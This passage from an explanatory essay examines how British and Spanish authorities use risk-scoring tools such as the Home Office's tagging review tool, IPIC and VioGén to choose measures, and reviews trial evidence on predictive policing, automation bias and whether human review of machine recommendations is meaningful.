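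Somebody has to decide who moves from one device to the other, and when. The researchers found that the Home Office used an automated system for this, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which determined both the type of device and the length of time. It works in roughly these steps:

1. A caseworker enters the person's record on the tag, including times when the battery ran out or the strap showed signs of tampering, along with missed reporting appointments and any vulnerabilities, such as an illness.
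2. The tool places the person in one of five tiers according to a harm score. The lowest tier is for scores under 150, and the scale runs up to 600.
3. Each tier carries a minimum number of months on a tag. The Home Office's *Immigration bail* (2025), the January edition of the guidance, contains the table.
4. The tool shows its result in red or green and supplies a ready-made sentence declaring that the result is proportionate.

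According to the Home Office's training materials, the tool's options do not include ending the monitoring, although the published policy allows it. A caseworker who thinks a person no longer needs any device must therefore decide this without help from the tool, and may well have to explain why the record shows a different result.

The missing option of using no device undermines the ready-made sentence. A measure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would serve that aim well enough, and the burden on the person is not excessive. Deciding this means comparing the device with the alternatives, including no device. A tool without that option can at best show that one device is milder than the other. Someone also wrote the sentence before the case existed, so it cannot show that anyone weighed this person's illness or family life against the risk that they will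 disappear.

The minimum periods have a similar effect. If the harm score is based on past offences, keeping the battery charged and attending every appointment does not lower it. Good conduct may therefore not help until the minimum period ends, even though a breach can count against the person from the first week. Some breaches are also weak evidence of a risk of absconding, since a battery can run down because the person is ill or has nowhere to charge it.

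It is also doubtful that the measures the tool chooses between are effective. According to Privacy International's *UK Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on electronic monitoring*, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee found too little evidence that GPS tagging works in immigration cases and was unconvinced that it should be a bail condition. The committee asked the Home Office to review whether the practice was proportionate.

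The evidence about the tool dates from 2023 to early 2025, and the Home Office may have changed or dropped the tool since then. A new edition of the bail guidance came out in June 2025, and its only announced change concerned digital reporting.

### The menu as a hidden choice

Whoever drew up the options in systems like these made a larger choice than the official who asks whether a result is the right one among them, and made it for every case at once. In Spain the State Secretary for Security made that choice by signing the instruction, while in Britain the department that does the tagging made it, and neither table needed a vote in parliament.

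The two menus differ most in what an official can add to them. The Spanish table sets minimum measures, and the police may add any others they think will protect the woman. They also adapt the mandatory measures to her circumstances and remove unsuitable advice from a standard safety plan. The British tool offers a closed list, so a caseworker has to know the policy well to notice the omitted option.

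A list of measures influences what officers suggest even when they are free to go beyond it. As the risk level rises in Spain, the police advise the woman first to make her profiles private, then to delete them and change her number, and finally to build a new digital identity. Treatment for the man's drinking or violence is not listed at any level. An officer could suggest it but would have to think of it, while the advice to the woman comes up automatically. The list therefore reflects a choice about who has to rearrange their life. There are good reasons for that choice, since the woman can change her phone number today and the man may refuse treatment or fail at it.

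The Home Office's own guidance accounts better for the limits of a table. When staff decide whether to ban someone on bail from studying, they can consult a list that matches each immigration status with a suggested condition. The list usually suggests a ban for an adult who has lost every asylum appeal, but never for a child. The Home Office warns staff not to use the list by itself, because the suggestion may be wrong in a particular case. A ban takes more work to impose than no condition, because staff must consider whether the person is about to sit important exams and an official of at least a certain grade must authorise it. If staff are in doubt, the default is to set no study condition.

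Spain instead makes leniency harder, because officials can raise a score but not lower it at the point of scoring. Neither direction is right in general. A raise-only rule suits a system whose worst error is leaving someone without protection. In a system that mainly restricts a person, the same rule would prevent officials from correcting a score that is too high. The general guidance for the tag tool at least implies that caseworkers may depart from the result in either direction, because it requires them to consider the facts of each case. However, the ready-made sentence makes it easier to agree with the result than to depart from it.

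People can challenge a selection rule only if they know how it treated them. Spanish police must tell the woman her level, the main factors behind it and the dangers she faces, in a form that leaves a legal record. She can then point out any important factor that is missing. The man learns that the authorities are processing his data and, if a court has restricted him, that the police are monitoring the case. The measures do not include telling him the level, although it determines how closely officers watch him. Some secrecy makes sense, because a man who knew which answers had raised the level might put pressure on the woman who gave them.

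That reason hardly applies to people on immigration bail, whose records concern their own tag batteries and appointments. They receive a notice of their conditions, but unless it also includes their harm score and recorded breaches, someone whose tag had a faulty battery cannot know that the fault may be why they are still tagged.

### If software wrote the rule itself

A table treats very different people alike, but a lawyer can read it and a woman's representative can check whether the police followed it. A learned policy would replace the table with a program trained on past cases. For each person it would estimate how much harm would follow under each available measure, and pick the measure with the best balance. In its simplest form, it would choose the measure *m* that minimises

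*H*(*m*) + λ*C*(*m*),

where *H* is the expected harm to the woman, *C* is the cost in officers' hours, and λ is the amount of harm that the authority would accept to save one hour.

The Spanish table also contains such a trade-off, but it is hidden in the cut-off points. In a learned policy, someone has to enter λ as a number, which would at least make the choice visible if the authority published it. A designer can also forget to include a harm. This formula has no term for the burden on the man, so the program would count only the officers' time against following him day and night. The program also chooses only from a list that someone wrote, so if the list leaves out ending the monitoring, no amount of training will lead the program to recommend it.

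VioGén's records would be hard to use for such training. Because the measures are mandatory, the police rarely give two similar women very different protection, so the records contain few direct comparisons that a program could use to learn what works better.

A language model that read the whole file would not depend on a list in the same way. It might find in the officer's notes that the man always waits outside the woman's workplace on Fridays, and propose that her employer change her shift, a measure that no table contains. But its proposal could depend on how the officer phrased the notes, and two women in the same position could get different proposals with no published rule to show that one of them had lost out. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment with simulated public-service files, one model often wrote things that contradicted the records. A fixed table cannot make that error,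 though it can consistently apply a wrong entry.

An authority could limit this risk by treating the model as Spain treats its officers. The table would set the minimum, and the model could propose additions but never remove anything. This would work for measures that protect the woman. But a person would have to justify each addition that restricts the man before it took effect, and the justification would have to be that person's own. A language model could easily replace the Home Office's ready-made sentence with a fluent paragraph about each individual, which would make it much harder to notice that no official had weighed the case.

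## Why a risk score does not say which measure is right

To choose a measure, an authority needs to know how likely a harm is, how much of that harm each measure would prevent, and how much each measure would burden the person subject to it. Spain's table of measures relies on assumptions about the last two for every level of risk, but the risk level contains no information about either.

A simple version of the choice needs four numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the authority does nothing, and *e* the share of that harm that a measure would prevent. *C* is the measure's cost to the person (not the officers' hours, as in the formula for a learned policy), and *H* is the weight of the harm in the same units as *C*. The authority should then pick the measure with the highest value of

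*p* × *e* × *H* − *C*.

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so a measure is worth taking only if its value is above zero. The risk score supplies only *p*, which is the same for every measure on the list because it is the risk before anyone acts.

### 846 men for one killing

VioGén's warning that a case is "of special relevance" comes from a second scale, introduced in 2019 to assess the risk of lethal or very serious violence. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and a mathematician in Valencia, worked out what would happen if courts detained the man in every such case.

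Between 2014 and 2023, men in Spain killed about 53 partners or former partners a year. Only about 16 of these women had reported violence beforehand, so the police could have assessed only their cases. The lethality scale catches about 80% of such cases at best, or 13 women. In the first nine months of 2024, an average of about 11,000 cases carried the warning. If the police detained the man in every one of those cases, they would hold 846 men for each killing prevented. If all 53 women had reported the violence, the scale might have caught 42 killings, and the figure would be 262.

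This compares the number of cases open at one time with the killings of a whole year, during which some cases lose the warning and others gain it, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It makes most sense as years of detention. The state would impose roughly 846 of them for each killing it prevented.

Thirteen killings in 11,000 cases is a probability of about 0.12%. The table below applies the formula to that risk, with *H* set at 1,000.

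| Measure | *e* | *C* | Value at *p* = 0.12% | Risk above which it beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Patrol | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.26 | 0.03% |
| Detention | 0.95 | 20 | −18.86 | 2.1% |

Detention prevents far more than a patrol does, but it is still much worse than doing nothing. It would be better than the patrol only if the risk were above about 3%. Between 2013 and 2015, 0.32% of cases at VioGén's high level ended in a killing.

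The weights are illustrative, and no data set contains them. They count one killing as heavily as 50 detentions, which a reader may well find too low. But to justify detention at a risk of 0.12%, a killing would have to outweigh nearly 900 detentions. Martínez Garay and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a formula. They think the warning is a good argument for more police protection but a bad one for detention, because the same error rate harms the men far more when the measure is detention.

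They also think it unreasonable to expect any algorithm to end these killings. Of the 94 women killed between 2007 and 2016 after reporting violence, at least 64 had been at the two lowest levels. This need not mean the system failed, because most women in VioGén are at those levels, and the risk to each of them was much lower than at the high level. For women at these levels, the formula favours measures that cost almost nothing, such as the police contact number, even if these prevent only a little.

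*p* and *H* must also refer to the same harm. VioGén's ordinary levels estimate the risk of any new violence, however minor, including a breach of a court order. Multiplying that probability by the weight given to a killing would make almost any measure look worthwhile.

The estimate of *p* can also depend on who goes back to the police. Women born abroad are over-represented at VioGén's lowest levels, which the ministry attributes to their reporting fewer new assaults after the first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues ask whether these women suffer fewer assaults or only report fewer. They found that, relative to each group's population, men killed about five times as many foreign-born women who had already reported violence as Spanish-born women who had done so. This is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the scores are too low, because foreign-born women report violence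 more often in the first place. A proper test would compare killings per VioGén case.

### A list of names without a measure

Knowing *e* requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without the measure. The value of *e* can differ greatly between people at similar risk, and the people at highest risk are not always the ones a measure helps most. Suppose one group has a 10% risk of being shot and a measure prevents one in twenty of those shootings, while another group has a 4% risk and the measure prevents half. For every 100 people, the measure prevents half a shooting in the first group and two in the second, but a ranking by risk would give the first group priority.

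In 2013, Chicago's police department tried a ranked list of 426 people at high risk of being murdered, which a university team had produced from arrest records. The model counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

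Headquarters let the district commanders decide what to do with the people on the list and gave them very little practical guidance. Most commanders told officers to visit people at home or talk to them if they ran into them. In more than two-thirds of the 48 progress presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

The researchers compared the 426 with people who had similar criminal records and risk scores but were not on the list. Over the following year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have a recorded encounter with an officer, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is based on nine people on the list and five in the comparison group. The police department explained that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, even though the model predicted who would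 be killed.

Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced. But the researchers found a similar fall when they repeated the analysis with a start date some months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list was introduced. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

Chicago did not choose the names at random, and statistical matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The study also cannot show whether the idea was wrong or was hardly tried. It does show that a prediction achieves little alone. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, yet 99.3% of them survived the year. The model's developers report that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version's list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a large improvement in *p*, but it doesn't help a commander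 decide what an officer should do after knocking on the door. Saunders and colleagues add that wrongly listing someone matters little if the response is inexpensive and benign, but can become "a huge problem" if it is invasive.

A later trial in Chicago began with a specific measure, an 18-month job combined with cognitive behavioural therapy. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men to the programme or a control group. An algorithm had picked some of the men, and outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods others. Both methods found men in real danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months.

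According to NBER's summary of the trial, *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy*, 78% of the men outreach workers referred started the programme, but only 37% of those the algorithm picked did. A job programme cannot help a man who never attends, however accurate his risk score is. The men the outreach workers referred had lower predicted risk but similar actual risk, so the workers evidently knew things that were not in the records. Overall, the trial's main index of serious violence did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although shootings and killings fell sharply among the men outreach workers referred.

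### Trials of forecasts for places

Researchers have run more experiments on places than on people, because a police force can change its patrol map every day. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Los Angeles. Software and a human analyst each predicted where burglaries and car crime would occur in a police division, marking twenty squares, 150 metres across, on a map. Each day, officers received one of the two maps at random. The trial covered three divisions and 510 days, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds of map.

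The software forecast crime better than the analyst did. In one division, its squares contained 4.7% of the crimes on days when officers did not have its map, while the analyst's squares contained 2.1% on comparable days. The researchers also report that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's maps had no significant effect.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because both estimates are so imprecise that the gap between them could easily be chance. The estimates also depend on comparing days with more and less patrol time, which was not randomly assigned. Officers have less time to patrol on busy days, which alone could make patrols appear to reduce crime. In the Foothill division, where each map was used for 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. Saunders and colleagues also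 point out that developers of the software were among the study's authors.

An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, also tested whether a better forecast leads to less crime. Three police districts sent special operations to blocks where a model predicted property crime, and three others sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. Both groups received overtime funding. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), published by the US National Institute of Justice, reports no significant difference in crime between the groups over seven months.

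In two of the districts with forecasts, both under the same commander, property crime fell by an average of 35% in the first four months. Then the districts put less effort into the operations, and crime rose back to the level of the control districts. The officers' work may have mattered more than the map, but this is only a hypothesis, because there were only six districts and the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards.

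*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) came closest to isolating *e*, because it used the same forecast method throughout and varied the response. It randomly divided 20 districts into four groups. In one group, officers heard about the predicted areas at the start of their shift. A second group also sent a marked patrol car to those areas, and a third sent plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car. The fourth group did not see the forecasts.

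Property crime was 31% lower where the marked cars patrolled than in the control districts. Neither the unmarked cars nor telling officers about the forecasts made a noticeable difference. If these results are right, whether the same kind of forecast is useful depends on how police respond to it. But the 31% difference was not statistically significant (p-value 0.208), and the plausible range ran from a fall of 73% to a rise of 77%. The areas were so small that the five control districts together recorded only 68 property crimes in them during the three-month phase. In the violent-crime phase, there were even fewer crimes to count, and the districts with marked cars did slightly worse than the control districts.

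The evidence for targeted patrols in general is better. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, a meta-analysis from 2024, concludes that patrols prevent more crime when police target them more closely at particular places and times. There is little evidence that software improves on an ordinary map of recent crimes. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 articles, but only six of them met the strongest standard of evidence, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview from July 2026.

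An authority can therefore make a reasonable guess at *e* for a marked car on a street with many burglaries, but it cannot use that estimate for a tag or a detention order. Those measures act on one person continuously and impose burdens that a passing patrol car does not.

### Why old case files mislead

A program trained on authorities' millions of records of people, measures and outcomes can be wrong about which measures work, because officials chose those measures in response to the risk and the measures then changed the outcomes.

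Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 women at the extreme risk level would be assaulted again without protection, and that officers guarding them around the clock reduce this to two. Of 100 women at the low level, who receive little more than a phone number, five are assaulted again. A program trained on these outcomes would estimate the risk at 2% for the extreme level and 5% for the low level. If those figures are treated as the risk without protection, the program will recommend withdrawing the guards from the women who need them most.

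A program can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Say that occasional patrols cut the risk of assault for women at the medium level from 12% to 8%. These women are still assaulted more often than women at the low level who have no patrols, so a program comparing the two groups would rate patrols as harmful, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

The calculation with 846 men has the same problem. The 13 killings happened while the police were already protecting women, so the risk without any protection may be higher than 0.12%. In the Los Angeles trial, the share of crimes inside the software's squares fell from 4.7% to 3.9% once officers began patrolling them. The drop is small enough to be chance, but a patrol that prevents crime in those squares makes the forecast look less accurate.

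Random assignment solves the problem because chance, not danger, determines who gets the measure. It would be unethical to leave a threatened woman unprotected for an experiment, but the police could compare two kinds of protection when they do not know which is better. They could also compare women just above and just below a risk-score cut-off. These women are in nearly the same danger but receive different protection, so a difference in their outcomes would be good evidence of the protection's effect. Chicago could have used this method if it had listed everyone above a fixed score, as it first planned. Its officials instead chose among the high scorers, so the researchers had to rely on matching.

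### A metric called "police protection"

A Spanish proposal shows how an accuracy score can hide a choice between measures. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained on more than 40,000 VioGén reports. The paper sorts closed cases into three groups by the number of later assaults: "No" for none, "Low" for one or two, and "High" for three or more. The program works out an average profile for each group and assigns each new case to the group with the most similar profile.

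To compare the program with VioGén, they invented a score called "police protection". It adds together

- the share of cases labelled "No" in which no further assault followed,
- a combined accuracy score for the "Low" group, and
- the share of true "High" cases that the program found.

The highest possible total is 3. The new program reached 1.59 and VioGén 1.18.

Despite its name, the score measures only how well the program sorts cases, so it would stay the same if the police did nothing with the result. Giving the three parts equal weight is a policy choice, because finding 10% more of the "High" cases then counts as much as being right about 10% more of the women labelled "No". Counting assaults without regard to how serious they are is another policy choice. A woman killed in a single later attack would belong to the "Low" group, while three lesser incidents would make a case "High".

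The second metric, "resources overload", counts cases in which the program predicted too much risk. Labelling a "No" case "Low" adds 1 to the count, labelling a "Low" case "High" adds τ, which stands for the extra work of close surveillance, and labelling a "No" case "High" adds 1 + τ. The new program wasted less police effort than VioGén when τ was small, and slightly more when τ was above about 0.5.

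González-Prieto and colleagues want police to measure τ in the field and let decision-makers set a limit on the overload. In their example, accepting 4% more overload brings 13% more "protection". Officials could at least argue about that trade-off. But the overload covers only the police's work. Like the formula for a learned policy, it leaves out the burden on the man, so *C* is missing.

Earlier measures distort both metrics. If the police protected a woman so well that the man never attacked her again, her case counts as "No". A program that labelled it "High" then scores worse and adds to the overload, although it may have been right about the danger. According to the proposal's discussion section, when nothing bad happens, either the protection worked or the prediction was wrong, and a control group is impossible for legal and moral reasons.

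Another part of the proposal could have provided something close to an experiment on the effect of protection. To make the change gradual, the researchers suggest mixing the old system and the new program at random, with the new program's share growing over time. Where the two disagreed, chance would partly determine a woman's risk level, and therefore her protection. This would need the same ethical approval as any experiment, and the women in it would have a right to know. The ministry did not introduce VioGén-2 this way.

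### Officials do not know these numbers either

An official who chooses between a patrol and a tag does not have figures for *e* and *C*. Few officials see the outcomes of enough cases to learn which measures work, and what they do see is distorted in the same way as the old files used to train a program. An officer who has guarded ten women, none of whom came to harm, cannot tell whether the guarding helped. If missing numbers were a reason to keep software from choosing measures, they would seem to be a reason to keep officials from choosing them too.

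Writing the formula down also makes the weights visible. A judge who detained a man solely because of a 0.12% risk would be acting as if a killing outweighed nearly 900 detentions, though the judge might never have thought of it that way. Once the number is explicit, a parliament can debate it and a defence lawyer can challenge it. A city could also discover that two of its courts were using weights that differed by a factor of ten.

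This is a good argument for stating the weights, but a weaker one for letting software apply them, because an official can ask about the particular case. If the woman says that a police car outside her house would enrage the man, *e* for a patrol may be below zero, meaning the patrol would put her in more danger. If he drives a lorry for a living, a tag that confines him to one district may put him out of work. The outreach workers in Chicago had this kind of knowledge. A program could use it too, but somebody would first have to ask for it and enter it, and a form with a closed list of questions may have no room for the answer.

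A number can also look more certain than it is. Someone who wants more detention can raise *H* until the formula recommends it, and the software would then apply that weight in every case. The sum also permits any burden on one person if the expected benefit to others is large enough, which the legal duty of proportionality does not always allow.

An AI agent could read all of these trials in minutes and would probably estimate *e* better than most officers, at least for patrols. Good evidence is lacking for GPS tags on people on immigration bail, so the agent would have to guess, as the caseworker does now.

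## Whether an official who reviews the machine's choice still decides

When critics object to one of these systems, the authority usually answers that a human makes the final decision. The Ministerio del Interior gives this answer about VioGén, the Home Office about its casework tools, and the Department of Homeland Security about much of its AI. An official really decides only if the measure would have been different had the official viewed the case differently, and a signature does not prove that. The official needs enough information and time to form a view, and the authority and willingness to act on it.

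Psychologists call the habit of following a machine's advice despite seeing evidence against it automation bias. A review can also fail without this bias, as when a caseworker never opens the file and so never sees any evidence against the advice.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Spanish police are the standard example of officials who accept the machine's choice. According to The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), officials said officers accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *IA que sugiere soluciones*, still gives the 95% figure in the present tense and credits an audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms from outside. But the figure in Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis by J. Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén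 algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also refers to a 2014 study.

So the citations lead back to one count that is at least twelve years old. Since then the ministry has revised the form, added the lethality scale and replaced the whole system with VioGén-2. The officials who spoke to The New York Times may have had a newer count, but the article doesn't give its period or sample. No newer figure appears to be public.

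The 95% figure originally referred to the share of assessments in which the level stayed as the system had set it. On the next page of its audit, Eticas writes instead that 95% of police officers decided not to change the score. If every officer changed one assessment in twenty, the first claim would be true but the second would not. Eticas' English summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, then concludes that "it is the system that decides" which protection each woman gets.

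The machine may in effect be deciding, but the 95% agreement rate cannot show that. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) explains that the 2019 protocol already allowed officers to raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. If the same rule applied in 2014, officers who thought a level was too high could not change it and were counted as agreeing.

A larger sample from Catalan prisons gives a similar result. Staff there use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The Spanish magazine Telos cites a report in the newspaper La Vanguardia that staff had contradicted the tool in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009.

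One case shows how a risk score can influence people other than the officer who accepts it. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to get home. An officer clicked through 35 questions, VioGén rated her risk "low", and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbours told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after she went to the police.

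In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing the "negligible" risk rating from the police's VioGén system and her husband's clean record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. The judge was formally a second, independent check on the police assessment, but used its score as a reason to refuse the order.

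Reporters chose these cases because they ended in killings, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. Martínez Garay and her team interviewed judges and concluded that judges generally give VioGén's risk level limited weight.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and officials reject 50 of them, a 95% acceptance rate. If 80 recommendations were wrong, officials accepted at least 30 of the wrong ones. If none were wrong, all 50 rejections were mistakes.

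| What officials do | Wrong before review | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 50, all of them wrong | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Reject 50 at random | 80 | 4 | 46 | 122 |
| Reject 50 when none is wrong | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The acceptance rate is identical in all three rows. In the second, the review makes things considerably worse. If *c* of the 50 rejections are correct, the number of errors left in the first two rows is

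(80 − *c*) + (50 − *c*) = 130 − 2*c*,

so the officials improve on the system only if more than 25 of their 50 rejections are correct. This assumes that the choice is a simple yes or no. With a longer list of measures, an official can rightly reject one and then pick another that is just as bad.

It also assumes that every error does the same harm, which is false for VioGén. If leaving a woman in danger is ten times as bad as protecting her needlessly, raising risk levels is worthwhile as long as more than one raise in eleven is right. Officers could therefore raise levels in far more than 5% of cases, usually be wrong, and still be doing their job well.

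An acceptance rate becomes informative once the error rate is known. In the earlier example of a million drivers, fewer than one flag in a hundred was right, so an analyst who accepted 95% of the flags would clearly not be reviewing them. For VioGén, nobody can work out the error rate from outcomes alone. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The New York Times, about 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported being harmed again. But a "low" rating does not rule out further harm, so a later assault does not prove that the rating was wrong when the officer accepted it.

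### A tool that makes rejection more work

It is more useful to examine how a tool treats acceptances and rejections than to count them. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) system searches migrants' records and recommends actions for officials to consider. In *Automating the hostile environment*, based on a year of freedom-of-information requests, the campaign group Privacy International reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. A rejection can also be changed for longer than an acceptance.

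Giving the explanation takes little effort, but officials must do it every time they choose one of the two answers, and the other doesn't require it. The unequal time limits are harder to interpret. They may let an official correct a hasty rejection, which is harmless. But they also make a hasty acceptance final sooner, and that is the error that can lead to enforcement against someone.

Designers have an innocent reason to ask officials why they reject the machine's choices, because rejections show where a rule goes wrong and the explanations help to fix it. But a designer looking for errors would also want explanations of some acceptances, since the errors officials missed are among the choices they accepted.

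The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, records the Home Office's reply. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. That extra step is a safeguard only if someone looks at the case again.

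The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found training materials that mention bail conditions, "returns" and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office denies that the tool is used to decide bail conditions or removal directions, and says that it only suggests which case to handle first. Yet the same reply describes the output as a recommendation about the next immigration action to consider. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC recommends reviewing a person's bail conditions but not what those conditions should be.

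Even on the narrower account, caseworkers review only part of IPIC's choice. They can reject a person it ranked at the top of the list, but they do not review the people at the bottom, some of whom may have been waiting years for a decision.

In a dispute about secrecy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) read the unredacted documents and accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it did not observe caseworkers using it. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO under data protection law on 18 August 2025, covers both IPIC and the tool for reviewing GPS tags. It alleges that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was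 investigating and that Privacy International wanted an enforcement notice to stop the processing. By May 2026 Privacy International had announced no outcome.

### What officials do with advice

If people deferred to computers by nature, human review would be nearly worthless everywhere. The experiments do not support anything so general.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts. Everyone saw a prediction of how the teachers would perform and information that contradicted it. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the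 third (1,345 civil servants).

In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, and it made no difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had been made wary by a recent scandal in which Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

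This work is now often cited for the opposite of what it found. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), for example, cites it for the claim that people systematically ignore contrary evidence when a machine advises them. The result is still limited, because it compares deference to machines with deference to experts, and people may defer too much to both. The participants also considered only one imaginary case, with no backlog.

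People's judgments can depend on whether they see the machine's advice before or after forming their own view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong support harmed the volunteers' judgments most when they saw it before giving their own. Sanz Gallardo describes a similar effect in Spanish police stations, where officers may start from the risk level and interpret the woman's account in light of it. She offers this as an explanation but does not measure it.

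Officials handling real cases sometimes catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made the screen show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

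Whether overriding an algorithm improves decisions depends heavily on who overrides it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed an offence if released, so they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make better use of information it lacked and to react less to a single dramatic fact.

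Together with the table above, this finding weakens the case for having officials override the machine more often. Most of these judges would have made more errors if they had rejected more of its recommendations with the same accuracy.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court calculated a risk score for about 1,900 arrested people and gave it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Seeing the score, however, made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what the defendants did afterwards. In this trial, the tool did little to improve decisions, but it did not take them over from the judge either.

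In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial and found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have produced worse decisions about cash bail. The language model was much less capable than those of late 2026, so the finding about language models may not last. But the results from the two courts together show that neither the person nor the software is always the better decider. Which is better depends on the court, the tool and what information the judge has that the tool lacks.

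### When the adviser can argue

A risk score is a bare number, while a language model supplies reasons, and the reasons read well whether or not they are right.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

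A machine's wrong advice can mislead even trained experts. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output.

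Neither study involved enforcement: the puzzle-solvers had no case file to consult, and the doctors had no prosecutor waiting for their decision. But both studies planted errors, which few authorities do, and so could measure how many people accepted a mistake. The results are a warning for anyone planning to let a language model draft the reasons for an ankle tag. Four well-written paragraphs about a man's history are harder for an official to reject than a score of 340, because the official has to find the false sentence rather than just hold a different opinion.

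### Time, rarity and blame

Suppose a system produces 400 flags a day and three reviewers each work seven hours without a break. They have a little over three minutes for each flag. That may be enough to check that a number plate matches the one in the photograph, but not to read a bail file and call the person's employer. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the three reviewers can do 63 a day, and they must either sign off the other 337 flags without a proper check or leave them unreviewed. Properly checking all 400 would take about 19 reviewers.

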